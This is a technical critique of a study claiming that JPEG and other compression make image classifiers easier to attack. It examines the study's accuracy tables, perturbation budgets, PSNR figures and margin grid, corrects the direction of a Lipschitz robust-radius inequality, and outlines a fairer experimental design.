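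They also write that the gap grows with the budget and that the two kinds of attack do comparable damage at small budgets. In percentage points, however, the gap is widest at 0.02 and shrinks at every step. As a proportion of the accuracy left after FGSM, it grows from 9% at 0.02 to about 16% at 0.06, then levels off. They also state that attacks after compression give strictly lower accuracy at every budget, but this is false for PGD at 0.06 and 0.08, where accuracy is zero in every version.

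The PGD columns are also hard to reconcile with the main table. JPEG makes PGD more effective at a budget of 0.02 and, by three images in 10,000, at 0.04. But in the main table, where plain PGD has a budget of 0.03, JPEG makes the attack much less effective, with 4.73% of images surviving instead of 0.01%. The version with JPEG may have run at its listed default of 0.02, but the table above gives 22.10% at that budget, not 4.73%.

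### Reversing the order

Evans and colleagues also compared compressing images before the attack with compressing them after it, on CIFAR-100. In this experiment, ResNet-18's accuracy was 23.38% under FGSM alone, 8.46% with JPEG applied before FGSM, and 45.86% with JPEG applied after it. Compressing after the attack recovered 40% of the accuracy lost to FGSM. The other ResNets followed the same pattern.

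The recovery agrees with older work. Dziugaite and colleagues found in 2016 that JPEG compression often undid much of the damage from small FGSM perturbations but was not enough against larger ones. Other mild distortions can also help. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* reports that lightly blurring images after the attack slightly improved detection of AI-generated images, much as light JPEG compression did.

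Evans and colleagues take the contrast between 8.46% and 45.86% as support for their claim that compression brings the decision boundaries closer. The support is weak, because the contrast would appear even if compression left the network as easy to attack as before. JPEG can damage the perturbation only when it is applied after the attack, and an attacker who planned for that would lose less of the attack's effect, as the experiments with simulated Facebook processing showed.

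A test of amplification has to compare FGSM results on compressed and uncompressed images. For this network, the result is 8.46% on compressed images and either 23.38% or 10.03% on uncompressed ones, depending on which of the conflicting figures is correct.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, is the most dependable known defence against ordinary pixel attacks. Evans and colleagues tested whether amplification persists in adversarially trained networks, using CIFAR-100 and a budget of 8/255. They are inconsistent about how many networks they tested, since they say four but name five and give results for six.

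Five of the six appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that records such networks' accuracy under AutoAttack and their lowest accuracy under any known attack. Evans and colleagues built the sixth, CoFAT, from a published method. The table sets their PGD results beside the leaderboard's figures.

| Network | No attack | PGD | JPEG, then PGD | AutoAttack, leaderboard | Best known attack, leaderboard |
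|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMAT | 75.22% | 41.24% | 36.74% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| MeanSparse | 75.13% | 42.58% | 37.22% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| MixedNuts | 83.08% | 44.71% | 36.53% | 41.91% | 41.80% |
| DKLDL | 73.85% | 41.06% | 35.91% | 39.18% | 39.18% |
| FDA | 63.56% | 37.79% | 29.82% | 34.64% | 34.64% |
| CoFAT | 75.22% | 53.35% | 45.95% | – | – |

JPEG lowered the accuracy of all six networks, by 4.50 to 8.18 points under PGD and by 6.77 to 8.83 points under FGSM. This is the most regular pattern in the CIFAR results. Unlike the ordinary ResNets, these networks still have substantial accuracy under attack, so it can fall further.

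Some of the plain PGD results look too strong. On DMAT, PGD left 41.24% accuracy, about 1.4 points less than the best attack on the leaderboard left. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains why this should be rare. AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, each run for 100 steps. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases.

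A plain PGD attack can still occasionally beat a more advanced one. In a comparison on 43 networks, Croce and Hein found that their improved PGD beat the best of six ordinary versions on 32 when all used the standard training loss. Most of the exceptions were networks that mask their gradients, where an extreme step size worked best. DMAT is a conventional adversarially trained network, so this explanation does not apply to it. A slightly different budget or different image preparation seems more likely than a record-breaking PGD attack.

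MeanSparse is a second such case, since its accuracy was 42.58% under plain PGD and 44.78% under AutoAttack. This isn't visible in the results from Evans and colleagues, which list 42.25% in a column labelled AutoAttack accuracy. For the leaderboard networks, that column actually gives the lowest accuracy known from any attack. According to RobustBench, the 42.25% came from an attack adapted to MeanSparse. When computing gradients, the attack replaces a component of the network that obstructs them with a smoother substitute. It is odd that plain PGD nearly matched this attack.

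CoFAT raises a different problem. Evans and colleagues report that their own version reaches 49.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, seven percentage points above the best network on the leaderboard. Its accuracy without an attack is the same as DMAT's to two decimal places.

They also state that JPEG has a smaller added effect on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones, because the former have larger margins. Their tables show the reverse for the ResNets. JPEG lowered accuracy under FGSM by 1.57 points on the standard ResNet-18 and by 3.53 on the standard ResNet-50, and both drops are smaller than those on any of the six adversarially trained networks. The statement holds only if the standard network in the comparison is ViT-L/16, or if the disputed 15-point gap is used for ResNet-18.

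The drop on the protected networks may not be amplification. JPEG alone may explain it, but the results do not include the networks' accuracy on compressed images without an attack. Of the images DMAT classified correctly, 54.8% stayed correct under PGD. If JPEG alone lowered DMAT's accuracy from 75.22% to about 67%, and PGD left the same share of the remaining correct images correct, accuracy would fall to the reported 36.74%. By the same calculation, losses of 8 to 15 points from JPEG alone would account for the drop under PGD on all six networks. On ImageNet, JPEG alone lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points at the harsher quality of 25. Testing the six networks on compressed images without an attack would show how much of the drop comes from JPEG alone, and Evans and colleagues have promised to release their code.

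## What an equal perturbation budget means

Evans and colleagues write that their perturbation budgets are identical across settings, which would isolate the effect of compression, but their default settings give FGSM a budget of 0.01 on the original image and 0.02 after JPEG. Matching the two numbers would not be enough to make the attacks comparable, because what a budget of 0.02 permits depends on whether it limits pixels or DCT coefficients, which norm measures the change, and which image the change is measured from. Two attackers with the same limit can also put very different effort into searching for a perturbation.

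### Pixels and coefficients

The DCT rotates a block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients without changing the sum of squares, so an L2 budget needs no conversion.

An L∞ budget allows different perturbations depending on whether it limits pixels or frequency coefficients. Limiting each of a block's 64 pixels to a change of ε confines the perturbation to a 64-dimensional cube. Limiting each coefficient to ε gives a cube of the same size but rotated, so the corners of each cube lie outside the other. For example, brightening all 64 pixels by ε stays within the pixel budget, but it raises the lowest-frequency coefficient by 8ε, eight times the coefficient budget, and leaves the other 63 unchanged.

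In the other direction, an attacker can change all 64 coefficients by ε and choose the signs so that their effects add up at one pixel (x, y). That pixel changes by

ε · (Σᵤ |aᵤ(x)|) · (Σᵥ |aᵥ(y)|)

where a₀ = 1/√8 and aᵤ(x) = ½ cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] for u from 1 to 7. Each sum comes to 2.64 for every pixel position, so the change is 2.64² ε, or about 7ε.

| Change to one block | Largest pixel change | Largest coefficient change | L2 size |
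|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by ε, all in the same direction | ε | 8ε | 8ε |
| Every coefficient by ε, signs aligned at one pixel | 7ε | ε | 8ε |

With ε = 0.02, or 5.1 grey levels, the coefficient attacker could change a single pixel by about 36 levels, 7 times the budget. The gap is wider in colour images because JPEG's colour conversion stretches distances as well as rotating the axes. The decoder computes blue as Y + 1.772 (Cb − 128), so changes of ε in both Y and Cb can add up to 2.77ε in blue. Multiplying by the factor of 7 gives a possible change of about 19ε in one blue value for a coefficient budget of ε. Because of the stretching, an L2 budget carries over exactly only within a single plane, such as a grey image.

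In *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020) show how much the choice of space matters. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD in pixels and in DCT coefficients, using the same numerical budgets in both. Across several networks trained to resist a mix of attacks, accuracy under the two L2 attacks differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Under the two L∞ attacks, with ε = 0.06, it differed by 3 to 16 points. A network trained only against the pixel L∞ attack kept 44% accuracy under that attack and 27% under the coefficient one. A network trained only against the coefficient L∞ attack kept 52% under that attack and 12% under the pixel one.

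The L2 agreement did not hold on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the two accuracies differed by 2 to 13 points. Clipping is a likely cause. Awasthi and colleagues clipped the pixels only after finding the coefficient perturbation, and because most pixels in these images are fully black or fully white, clipping would remove part of that perturbation.

Neither an L∞ budget on pixels nor one on DCT coefficients is a reliable guide to what people can see. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi et al., 2020) shows coefficient attacks on CIFAR-10 that look harmless but change pixels by well over 0.03, the usual limit for an invisible change. It also shows changes of at most 0.09 per pixel that are plainly visible because they are large in the DCT coefficients.

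Equal L2 size does not guarantee equal harm either. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) added random noise of fixed L2 size to ImageNet photographs. The noise fooled a ResNet-50 most often when confined to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, and least often when spread over all frequencies. So if compression changes which frequencies an attack uses, two perturbations of the same L2 size may differ in strength.

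A third possible unit is one step in the whole number that a JPEG file stores for each coefficient. At quality 10, one step changes pixels by 10 grey levels at the lowest luminance frequency and by up to 61 at the highest, compared with 2 and 24 at quality 50. A budget of "one step" therefore means little without the quality factor. Its advantage is that the steps roughly follow human vision. According to ISO/IEC (1993), the tables of step sizes that the JPEG standard offers only as examples come from experiments on the smallest changes that people notice.

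Evans and colleagues add their perturbation to decoded pixels, so comparing their attacks requires none of these conversions. But a reader who took their phrase "compressed representation space" to mean DCT coefficients would misjudge the permitted pixel change by up to a factor of 7, or 19 in colour.

### Distance from the original or from the compressed copy

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example by its distance from a natural input x, such as an image from the test set. Evans and colleagues instead limit the distance from the compressed copy C(x). The final image differs from the photograph by

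(C(x) − x) + η

and their budget covers only η.

The compression error, which the attack budget doesn't count, can be larger than the attack's perturbation. For JPEG alone at quality 25, the study reports a PSNR of 29.41 dB on ImageNet with ResNet-18. That corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 255 × 10^(−29.41/20), or 8.6 grey levels, compared with 5.1 for an attack budget of 0.02. The largest pixel error is at least as large as the root mean square, so the compressed copy would exceed an L∞ budget of 0.02, measured from the original photograph, before the attack began. The attacks use milder compression, at quality 55, for which the study gives no PSNR without an attack.

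There is still a good case for measuring the perturbation from the compressed copy, C(x). If a platform compresses every upload and discards the original, only C(x) is available downstream. A person checking for tampering could compare the attacked image only with C(x), and the classifier's natural inputs are also compressed. Researchers already accept this on ImageNet, where they don't count the compression that photographs went through before entering the data set toward the attacker's budget. For an operator who wants to know whether a lower quality setting makes the system easier to attack, C(x) is the right starting point.

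The argument fails when the attacker compresses the image. If an attacker saves a photograph at low quality and then perturbs it, a viewer who knows the original can see both changes, so the budget should cover the whole distance from x. Under that rule, compression cannot help an ideal attack, which already finds the most damaging image within ε of x, because every compressed and perturbed copy that obeys the limit is also within ε of x. If compressing first still lowered accuracy, it would be because the attack without compression had missed the most damaging image.

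### What the default settings allow

The listed defaults differ more for PGD than for FGSM. Without compression, the PGD budget is 2/255, or two grey levels, with five steps of one level each. After JPEG or PCA, the budget is 0.02, or 5.1 levels, with ten steps and no stated step size. The attack after compression has about two and a half times the budget and twice as many steps.

Differences of this size can affect accuracy more than compression does. In Evans and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, doubling FGSM's budget from 0.02 to 0.04 lowered accuracy by 19 points without compression, while the largest gap that JPEG produced at an equal stated budget was 6.4 points.

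Five is also a very small number of steps. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and steps of one grey level generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. They recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack doesn't improve. The number of steps matters most when the budget is large. With a budget of two grey levels, five one-level steps can move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other.

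Against ViT-L/16 on CIFAR, the same five steps would cover only a third of the stated budget of 0.06, and the distortion figures suggest that PGD did run this way. If the attack's random starting values are spread evenly between −ε and ε, their root mean square is ε/√3, or 8.8 grey levels for ε = 0.06. Five one-level steps in the same direction would raise it to about 9.4, while pushing most pixels to their limits would bring it closer to 15. The reported PSNR of 28.87 dB corresponds to 9.2 levels, so the final perturbation was hardly larger than the random noise it started from. Much of JPEG's apparent advantage on ViT-L/16 may therefore come from an unfinished attack on the uncompressed images.

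Giving attacks the same number of steps does not always equalize effort, because some run the network more often per step than others. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) therefore count every forward pass, which computes the network's output, and every backward pass, which computes a gradient, and stop each attack at the same total. They also tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. Comparing PGD with and without compression is simpler, since the same code can run on both versions of an image.

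### What the PSNR figures reveal

The main tables state a budget for most attacks on uncompressed CIFAR images but none for the attacks after compression. We can check the budgets using PSNR, which corresponds to a root-mean-square (RMS) change of 10^(−PSNR/20) on the 0–1 scale. An L∞ budget must be at least as large as this change, and for FGSM the two are equal apart from clipping at black and white. Converting an average PSNR gives a typical change, which is precise enough for the comparisons below. Where the tables state no budget, the third column uses the listed default.

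| Network and data set | Attack | Stated or default ε, in grey levels | PSNR | RMS change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | FGSM | 2.6 | 14.26 dB | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | JPEG, then FGSM | 5.1 | 31.41 dB | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD | 2.0 | 38.25 dB | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | JPEG, then PGD | 5.1 | 30.57 dB | 7.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 15.3 | 24.18 dB | 15.8 |
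| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | JPEG, then FGSM | 5.1 | 29.66 dB | 8.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PCA, then FGSM | 5.1 | 24.08 dB | 15.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 7.7 | 30.22 dB | 7.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | JPEG, then FGSM | 5.1 | 29.82 dB | 8.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PCA, then FGSM | 5.1 | 29.84 dB | 8.2 |

The ImageNet PSNR for FGSM is far lower than the attack's listed budget implies. All four networks have a PSNR between 14.2 and 14.6 dB, which corresponds to a budget of about 0.19, or nearly 50 grey levels. The listed default of 0.01 would give 40 dB. Either the attack ran at about 19 times its listed budget or the PSNR calculation contains an error. If the attack was that large, FGSM did less damage on the original photographs with a much bigger perturbation. That still would not establish amplification, because FGSM uses only the slope of the loss at the starting image, which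 is a poor guide to the loss 50 grey levels away.

PGD on the original ImageNet photographs also exceeded its listed budget. A limit of two grey levels keeps PSNR above 42 dB, but the reported values are close to 38 dB, so the budget must have been at least three levels and could have been four. PGD's disadvantage against the JPEG version was therefore probably smaller than the defaults suggest.

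It is unclear whether Evans and colleagues measured PSNR for attacks after compression relative to the original image or the compressed copy. With a budget of 0.02, PSNR relative to the compressed copy could not fall below 34.0 dB, but every attack after compression in the main tables has a lower PSNR. Either the budgets were larger than the default or the PSNR includes the compression error.

The PCA results suggest that error was measured against the original image. If the compression error and the perturbation are unrelated, their mean squared errors add. Subtracting plain FGSM's mean squared error from that of PCA followed by FGSM leaves 0.000089 on CIFAR-10 and 0.000087 on CIFAR-100, although FGSM's stated budget is twice as large on CIFAR-10. If both attacks used the same budget on each data set, this remainder is PCA's own contribution, a root-mean-square error of about 2.4 grey levels.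 PatchSVD's remainder is also nearly the same on both data sets, at just under 3 levels.

JPEG followed by FGSM does not fit this pattern. Its PSNR is almost the same on the two data sets, so its budget apparently did not double as plain FGSM's did. If the budget was the default 0.02 on both, JPEG's own error would be about 6.5 levels on each, which is plausible for quality 55. The JPEG version therefore probably had only a third of plain FGSM's budget on CIFAR-10 and still produced lower accuracy. This is the most favourable reading for Evans and colleagues, though some of the lost accuracy would come from JPEG's own damage to the image.

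The same default can't hold for every JPEG attack. FGSM uses its full budget at every pixel, so PGD with an equal budget should not produce a lower PSNR. But PSNR is lower for JPEG followed by PGD than for JPEG followed by FGSM on all three networks in the CIFAR-10 table and all four in the ImageNet table. Unless the PGD perturbations happened to reinforce the compression error, PGD had the larger budget.

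The best-matched comparisons are between plain FGSM and FGSM after PCA or PatchSVD, for the two ResNets on CIFAR. In these, compression lowered accuracy by only 0.26 to 1.51 points. But PCA and PatchSVD changed the images by only 2 to 3 grey levels, so we can infer little about heavy compression from these comparisons. For JPEG, the published figures include no comparison in which the budget is demonstrably the same with and without compression.

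### A fair comparison

To test whether compressed images are easier to attack, an experimenter would take each photograph in two versions, the original x and the compressed C(x), and keep only photographs that the network classifies correctly in both. This removes images that the network misclassifies because of compression alone. The experimenter would use the same quality factor in every run, including runs without an attack.

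Both versions would then face the same attack in decoded pixels, under the same norm and the same ε, with the perturbation measured from each version's own starting image. The step size, number of random starts and number of forward and backward passes would also match. Matching these settings doesn't help if both attacks stop too early, so the experimenter would keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling on both versions. Carlini and colleagues also advise against relying on FGSM alone and recommend judging each image by the most successful of several different attacks.

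The budgets need to be small enough for a difference to show. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) sets ε so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy, because attacks are harder to compare when accuracy is close to zero. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ε would have to be below 0.02, the smallest budget in Evans and colleagues' experiment, where PGD already left only 28.5% accuracy. The experimenter would choose one ε per network and use it for both versions, since tuning it separately for each would hide the effect.

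Testing at a single budget can still mislead. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) took a network trained against L2 attacks and tested it with an attack that warps the image. The network seemed well protected at small distortions, but the protection disappeared at larger ones. They therefore tested each attack at six distortion sizes, with separately calibrated scales for pixel and JPEG-coefficient attacks.

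Cinà and colleagues plot accuracy against every budget from zero up to the point where every image is misclassified. If the attack finds the smallest successful perturbation for each image, the area under this curve equals the average size of those perturbations, counting images misclassified without an attack as zero. Dividing the area by the accuracy without an attack gives the average robust radius of the correctly classified images. With the same photographs in both groups, a smaller average radius for C(x) than for x would be direct evidence that compression makes images easier to attack.

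Testing whether an attacker gains by compressing a photograph first requires a different experiment, with every distance measured from x. The attacker could start one search from C(x), or from the nearest point to it within the budget, and compare the result with a search that starts near x. Both searches would cover the same set of images, so any lasting advantage for the compressed start would show that the ordinary attack had missed adversarial examples within the budget.

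## Does compression shrink the classification margin?

Evans and colleagues explain amplification with a hypothesis they call decision space reduction. Among all the small changes anyone could make to an image, some leave the classifier's answer correct, and the hypothesis is that compression leaves fewer of them. In symbols, N(x) is a neighbourhood of an image x with true class y, and

R(x) = all points x′ in N(x) for which f(x′) gives class y

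R_C(x) = all points x′ in N(x) for which f(C(x′)) gives class y

Decision space reduction means that R_C(x) has a smaller volume than R(x).

A smaller margin can explain stronger attacks on compressed images only if three things are true. Compression must lower the margin, which is the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. A lower margin must mean a smaller robust radius, and a smaller radius must mean that attacks of a fixed size succeed more often. The third is nearly true by definition, because an ideal attack with budget ε succeeds on every image whose radius is below ε. But a smaller radius doesn't always help the attacker. If the radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, an attack limited to 0.1 still fails. The first two need evidence, and Evans and colleagues offer a measurement of the fall in margin and a proposition linking margin to radius.

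### A grid of altered images

They took 100 correctly classified images and altered each one along two directions. The direction u is the one in which the classifier's loss rises fastest, and v is a random direction at right angles to it. The altered images are

x(α, β) = clip(x + αu + βv)

where α and β run from −0.35 to 0.35 and "clip" keeps pixel values in their valid range. With 61 values of each, every image gets a grid of 3,721 altered copies. Evans and colleagues classified these copies without compression and after JPEG at qualities 95, 75, 50, 30 and 10. As quality fell, the share of copies assigned to the true class fell, the mean margin fell, and the share of copies with a negative margin rose.

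The two shares give the same information. A margin is negative exactly when another class outscores the true one, so the shares add up to 1, apart from ties.

Evans and colleagues mention no check that the 100 images were still correctly classified after compression, and they compute u at the uncompressed image. In their ImageNet experiments, JPEG at quality 25 made ResNet-50 misclassify at least 17% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Such images are already on the wrong side of the boundary before anyone perturbs them. They lower the averages, but they are not evidence that images still classified correctly after compression have moved closer to a boundary.

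The small size of the grid makes this problem worse. Both directions have length 1, so 0.35 is an L2 distance for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, it comes to 1.6 grey levels per value over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, and 0.23 levels over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 image. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers for the JPEG encoder would erase the 0.23-level change. On CIFAR at quality 10, every rounding step is at least 50, so an even change of 1.6 would push only about 3% of coefficients across a rounding boundary. Real gradients are less even, and some changes would survive compression.

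Over much of the grid, heavy compression probably produces nearly the same picture each time, so the classifier gives nearly the same answer. For each image, the share of correct copies would be close to 1 if the classifier still gets the compressed image right, and close to 0 otherwise. Averaged over 100 images, this share would approach the classifier's accuracy on compressed images, which falls with quality whether or not any decision boundary gets closer. The description of the measurement doesn't include the data set or the network, so it is hard to judge how far this applies.

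The grid also applies perturbation and compression in the wrong order. Evans and colleagues perturb each image and then compress it, so the classifier receives C(x + αu + βv). Their attacks instead perturb the compressed image, giving C(x) + η. In their own experiments, compression restored accuracy when the attack came before it.

The paper tries to reconcile the two findings by arguing that compressing an attacked image removes the parts of the perturbation that moved it across the decision boundary. This is plausible, but it conflicts with the paper's definition. An altered image that the classifier gets wrong before compression and right afterward belongs to R_C(x) but not to R(x), so every such image makes R_C(x) larger.

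A grid suited to the claim would start from C(x), recompute u there, leave out the second compression, and use only images that the classifier gets right in both versions. Even then, the share of correct copies would be only a loose guide to the radius. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) that images at the same distance from the boundary can have unsafe neighbourhoods of different sizes. A straight boundary at right angles to one axis and 0.2 from the centre of the grid cuts off 21% of it. A thin spike of another class that reaches to within 0.05 of the centre might take up only 2% of the grid, but the image would be four times closer to an error.

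### The Lipschitz bound points the other way

To connect the margin to the radius, Evans and colleagues use Lipschitz constants. A function h has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

Their Proposition 1 assumes that, near the image, the compressor has a constant L_C and the classifier's scores have a constant L_f. For the combined system g(x) = f(C(x)), they state that

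r_g(x) ≤ m(C(x)) / (L_f L_C)

where r_g is the robust radius and m(C(x)) is the margin after compression. If this were right, a small enough margin would force a small radius. The inequality should point the other way, as a derivation with L2 lengths shows.

The true class leads a rival class k by f_y − f_k. If the list of scores changes by a total length s, this lead changes by at most √2 · s, and it does so when one score falls while the other rises equally. The margin is the smallest of these leads, so the same limit applies to it. Therefore

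|m(C(x+δ)) − m(C(x))| ≤ √2 ‖f(C(x+δ)) − f(C(x))‖

≤ √2 L_f ‖C(x+δ) − C(x)‖

≤ √2 L_f L_C ‖δ‖

The margin after the perturbation is then at least

m(C(x)) − √2 L_f L_C ‖δ‖

which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m(C(x)) / (√2 L_f L_C). No perturbation that small can change the answer, so

r_g(x) ≥ m(C(x)) / (√2 L_f L_C)

This standard result gives a lower bound on the radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses it to limit how small a perturbation can be and still fool a network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula as a certificate, meaning a distance within which the classifier's answer cannot change. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also presents it as a guaranteed radius.

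Evans and colleagues correctly find that the scores change by at most L_f L_C ‖δ‖. At the end of their proof sketch, however, they wrongly conclude that the image crosses the boundary once this bound exceeds the margin. A bound larger than the margin means only that the image could cross. The actual change may be far smaller, or may favour the true class.

The published inequality also cannot hold because any number larger than a valid Lipschitz constant is itself valid. For example, a function with Lipschitz constant 10 also satisfies the definition with constant 1,000. Using the larger constant would make a lower bound on the robust radius less informative, but the bound would still be true. An upper bound would fall a hundredfold, and ever larger constants would "prove" that every robust radius is zero.

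With the direction of the inequality corrected, a smaller margin lowers the guaranteed radius, but the actual radius may stay the same or even grow. Both the proposition and the grid concern a perturbation δ added before compression. For an attack after compression, the bound no longer includes the compressor's constant, and the guaranteed radius is m(C(x)) / (√2 L_f).

### Rounding has no Lipschitz constant

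JPEG does not satisfy the proposition's assumptions in any case, because rounding is discontinuous and, as Brau and colleagues note, every Lipschitz function is continuous. Two coefficients a distance d apart, on either side of a rounding threshold, decode to values a full quantization step Q apart. Q/d grows without limit as d shrinks, so no finite L_C holds in a neighbourhood that contains a threshold. In a neighbourhood without one, the compressed image does not change, so L_C is zero and the formula divides by zero.

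PCA with directions fixed in advance is a projection, which never increases the distance between two images, so its L_C is 1. PatchSVD's output, however, can change abruptly, because a tiny change to a patch can alter which of the patch's layers are largest.

A weaker statement does hold for JPEG. Rounding moves each coefficient by at most half a step, so two coefficients that differ by d decode to values at most d + Q apart. For one 8×8 block of a grey image, leaving aside the final rounding of pixels,

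‖C(x+δ) − C(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + ‖Q‖

where ‖Q‖ is the square root of the sum of the 64 squared step sizes. At quality 50 it comes to 537 grey levels, or 2.1 on the 0–1 scale. A guarantee for attacks before compression would need a margin big enough to absorb that much change in every block. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary ResNet-56 that loses its entire margin within a distance of about 0.07 from a CIFAR-10 image, so the repaired bound guarantees nothing useful.

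### A classifier with two inputs

A very small example shows how the same fall in margin can make an image either easier or harder to attack. Suppose an "image" has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the classifier computes

s = z₁ + 10 z₂

The classifier outputs "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when s is negative. The cat score is s and the dog score is 0, so the margin for a cat image is s. The gradient of s is (1, 10), which has length √101, or about 10.05. Because the classifier is linear, dividing the margin by this length gives the exact distance to the boundary.

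A cat image at (4, 0.6) has a margin of 4 + 6 = 10 and a radius of 10 / 10.05 = 0.995. If compression discards z₂, as JPEG might discard a faint high-frequency pattern, the image becomes (4, 0) and its margin falls to 4.

An attacker who acts after compression can still change both numbers. The smallest successful attack moves the image by (−0.04, −0.396), almost entirely along z₂, and has length 4 / 10.05 = 0.398. This works because the classifier still responds to changes in z₂, even though the compressor set it to zero.

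An attacker who acts before compression gains nothing by changing z₂, since the compressor sets it to zero. To succeed, the attacker must reduce z₁ by 4.

| Case | Margin | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 10 | 0.995 |
| Compression, then attack | 4 | 0.398 |
| Attack, then compression | 4 | 4 |

Compression cuts the margin by 60% whether the attack comes before or after it. The radius shrinks by 60% for an attack after compression but quadruples for an attack before it. The example also contradicts Proposition 1, even without rounding. Discarding z₂ is a projection, so L_C is 1, and L_f is 10.05. The proposition would therefore limit the radius for an attack before compression to 0.398, a tenth of its true value.

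Discarding detail can raise the margin. For a cat at (4, −0.3), z₂ is misleading evidence, and the margin is 4 − 3 = 1. Dropping z₂ raises the margin to 4 and the radius for an attack after compression from about 0.1 to 0.398. Whether real images behave like the cat with z₂ = 0.6 or the cat with z₂ = −0.3 is an empirical question. Testing only correctly classified images biases the answer, because such a sample favours images whose fine detail happened to help the true class, and removing that detail will tend to lower their margins.

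If the designer retrained the classifier on compressed images, where z₂ is always zero, a weight on z₂ would serve no purpose. Without that weight, the score would be z₁ and the radius would be 4 in either order.

Something close to this happens in real networks. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) kept only the lowest 16×16 of the 32×32 spatial frequencies in each CIFAR-10 image. A DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary images classified 27.45% of the filtered images correctly. Networks trained on filtered images, either from scratch or as a final stage of training, reached about 90% test accuracy. The researchers also searched for the smallest perturbation in each frequency band that changed a network's answer, and found that networks trained on filtered images were almost insensitive to the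 frequencies the filter removed.

The same measurements suggest that the mechanism should depend on the data. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had boundaries at roughly similar distances in all frequency bands. An ImageNet ResNet-50 had boundaries that were close at low frequencies and distant at high frequencies, so in effect it already gives z₂ little weight. If lost high-frequency detail were the main cause of amplification, the amplification should be clearer in CIFAR networks than in ImageNet ones. Evans and colleagues found the clearest amplification on ImageNet, but the comparison is rough because the budgets were unequal and plain PGD succeeded almost every time against the CIFAR ResNets.

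### The margin needs its gradient

In the two-number example, the same margin of 4 gave a radius of 0.398 when the slope was 10.05 and a radius of 4 when the slope was 1. Dividing the margin by the slope gives the exact radius in both cases. For real networks this ratio is only an approximation, because the slope changes as the input changes, but it is still the right quantity to compare before and after compression.

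For one image, the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues tested had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to erase it, which is an average slope of nearly 150. They compared it with a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose guaranteed radius for the same image was about 0.24. By the certificate formula, that network's margin was 0.24 × √2, or 0.34. The ResNet-56 therefore had 30 times the margin, yet a perturbation less than a third as large could cause an error.

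Comparing the margins of images within a single network is safer than comparing margins across networks. Ngnawé and colleagues studied 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For 10,000 test images each, they compared the margin with the L∞ distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. In 30 of the networks, the image with the larger margin was also farther from the boundary in at least 84% of image pairs. In the worst network the figure was 64%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

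This gives Evans and colleagues some support, since margins often rank images correctly. But Ngnawé and colleagues tested ordinary test images and left other kinds of input, which would include compressed images, to future work. A network may respond to compressed images with both smaller scores and smaller gradients. All 32 networks were also adversarially trained, whereas the main amplification experiments used standard ones.

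Evans and colleagues acknowledge that compression can alter gradients as well as margins, but none of the three measures from their grid includes gradients. The missing comparison would take little compute. For every image that the network classifies correctly at both x and C(x), an experimenter would divide the margin at each point by the size of its gradient there and compare the two ratios. A lower ratio at C(x) would predict stronger attacks after compression, but a lower margin alone would not.

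### Random noise as a second measurement

Another route to the boundary distance needs no gradients. Suppose an image lies at distance d from the boundary of a linear classifier, and an experimenter adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds d:

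μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at 0.23. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this case to explain why adversarial perturbations can be so small. On a CIFAR image the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, so rare errors at that distance imply an error more than 20 times closer.

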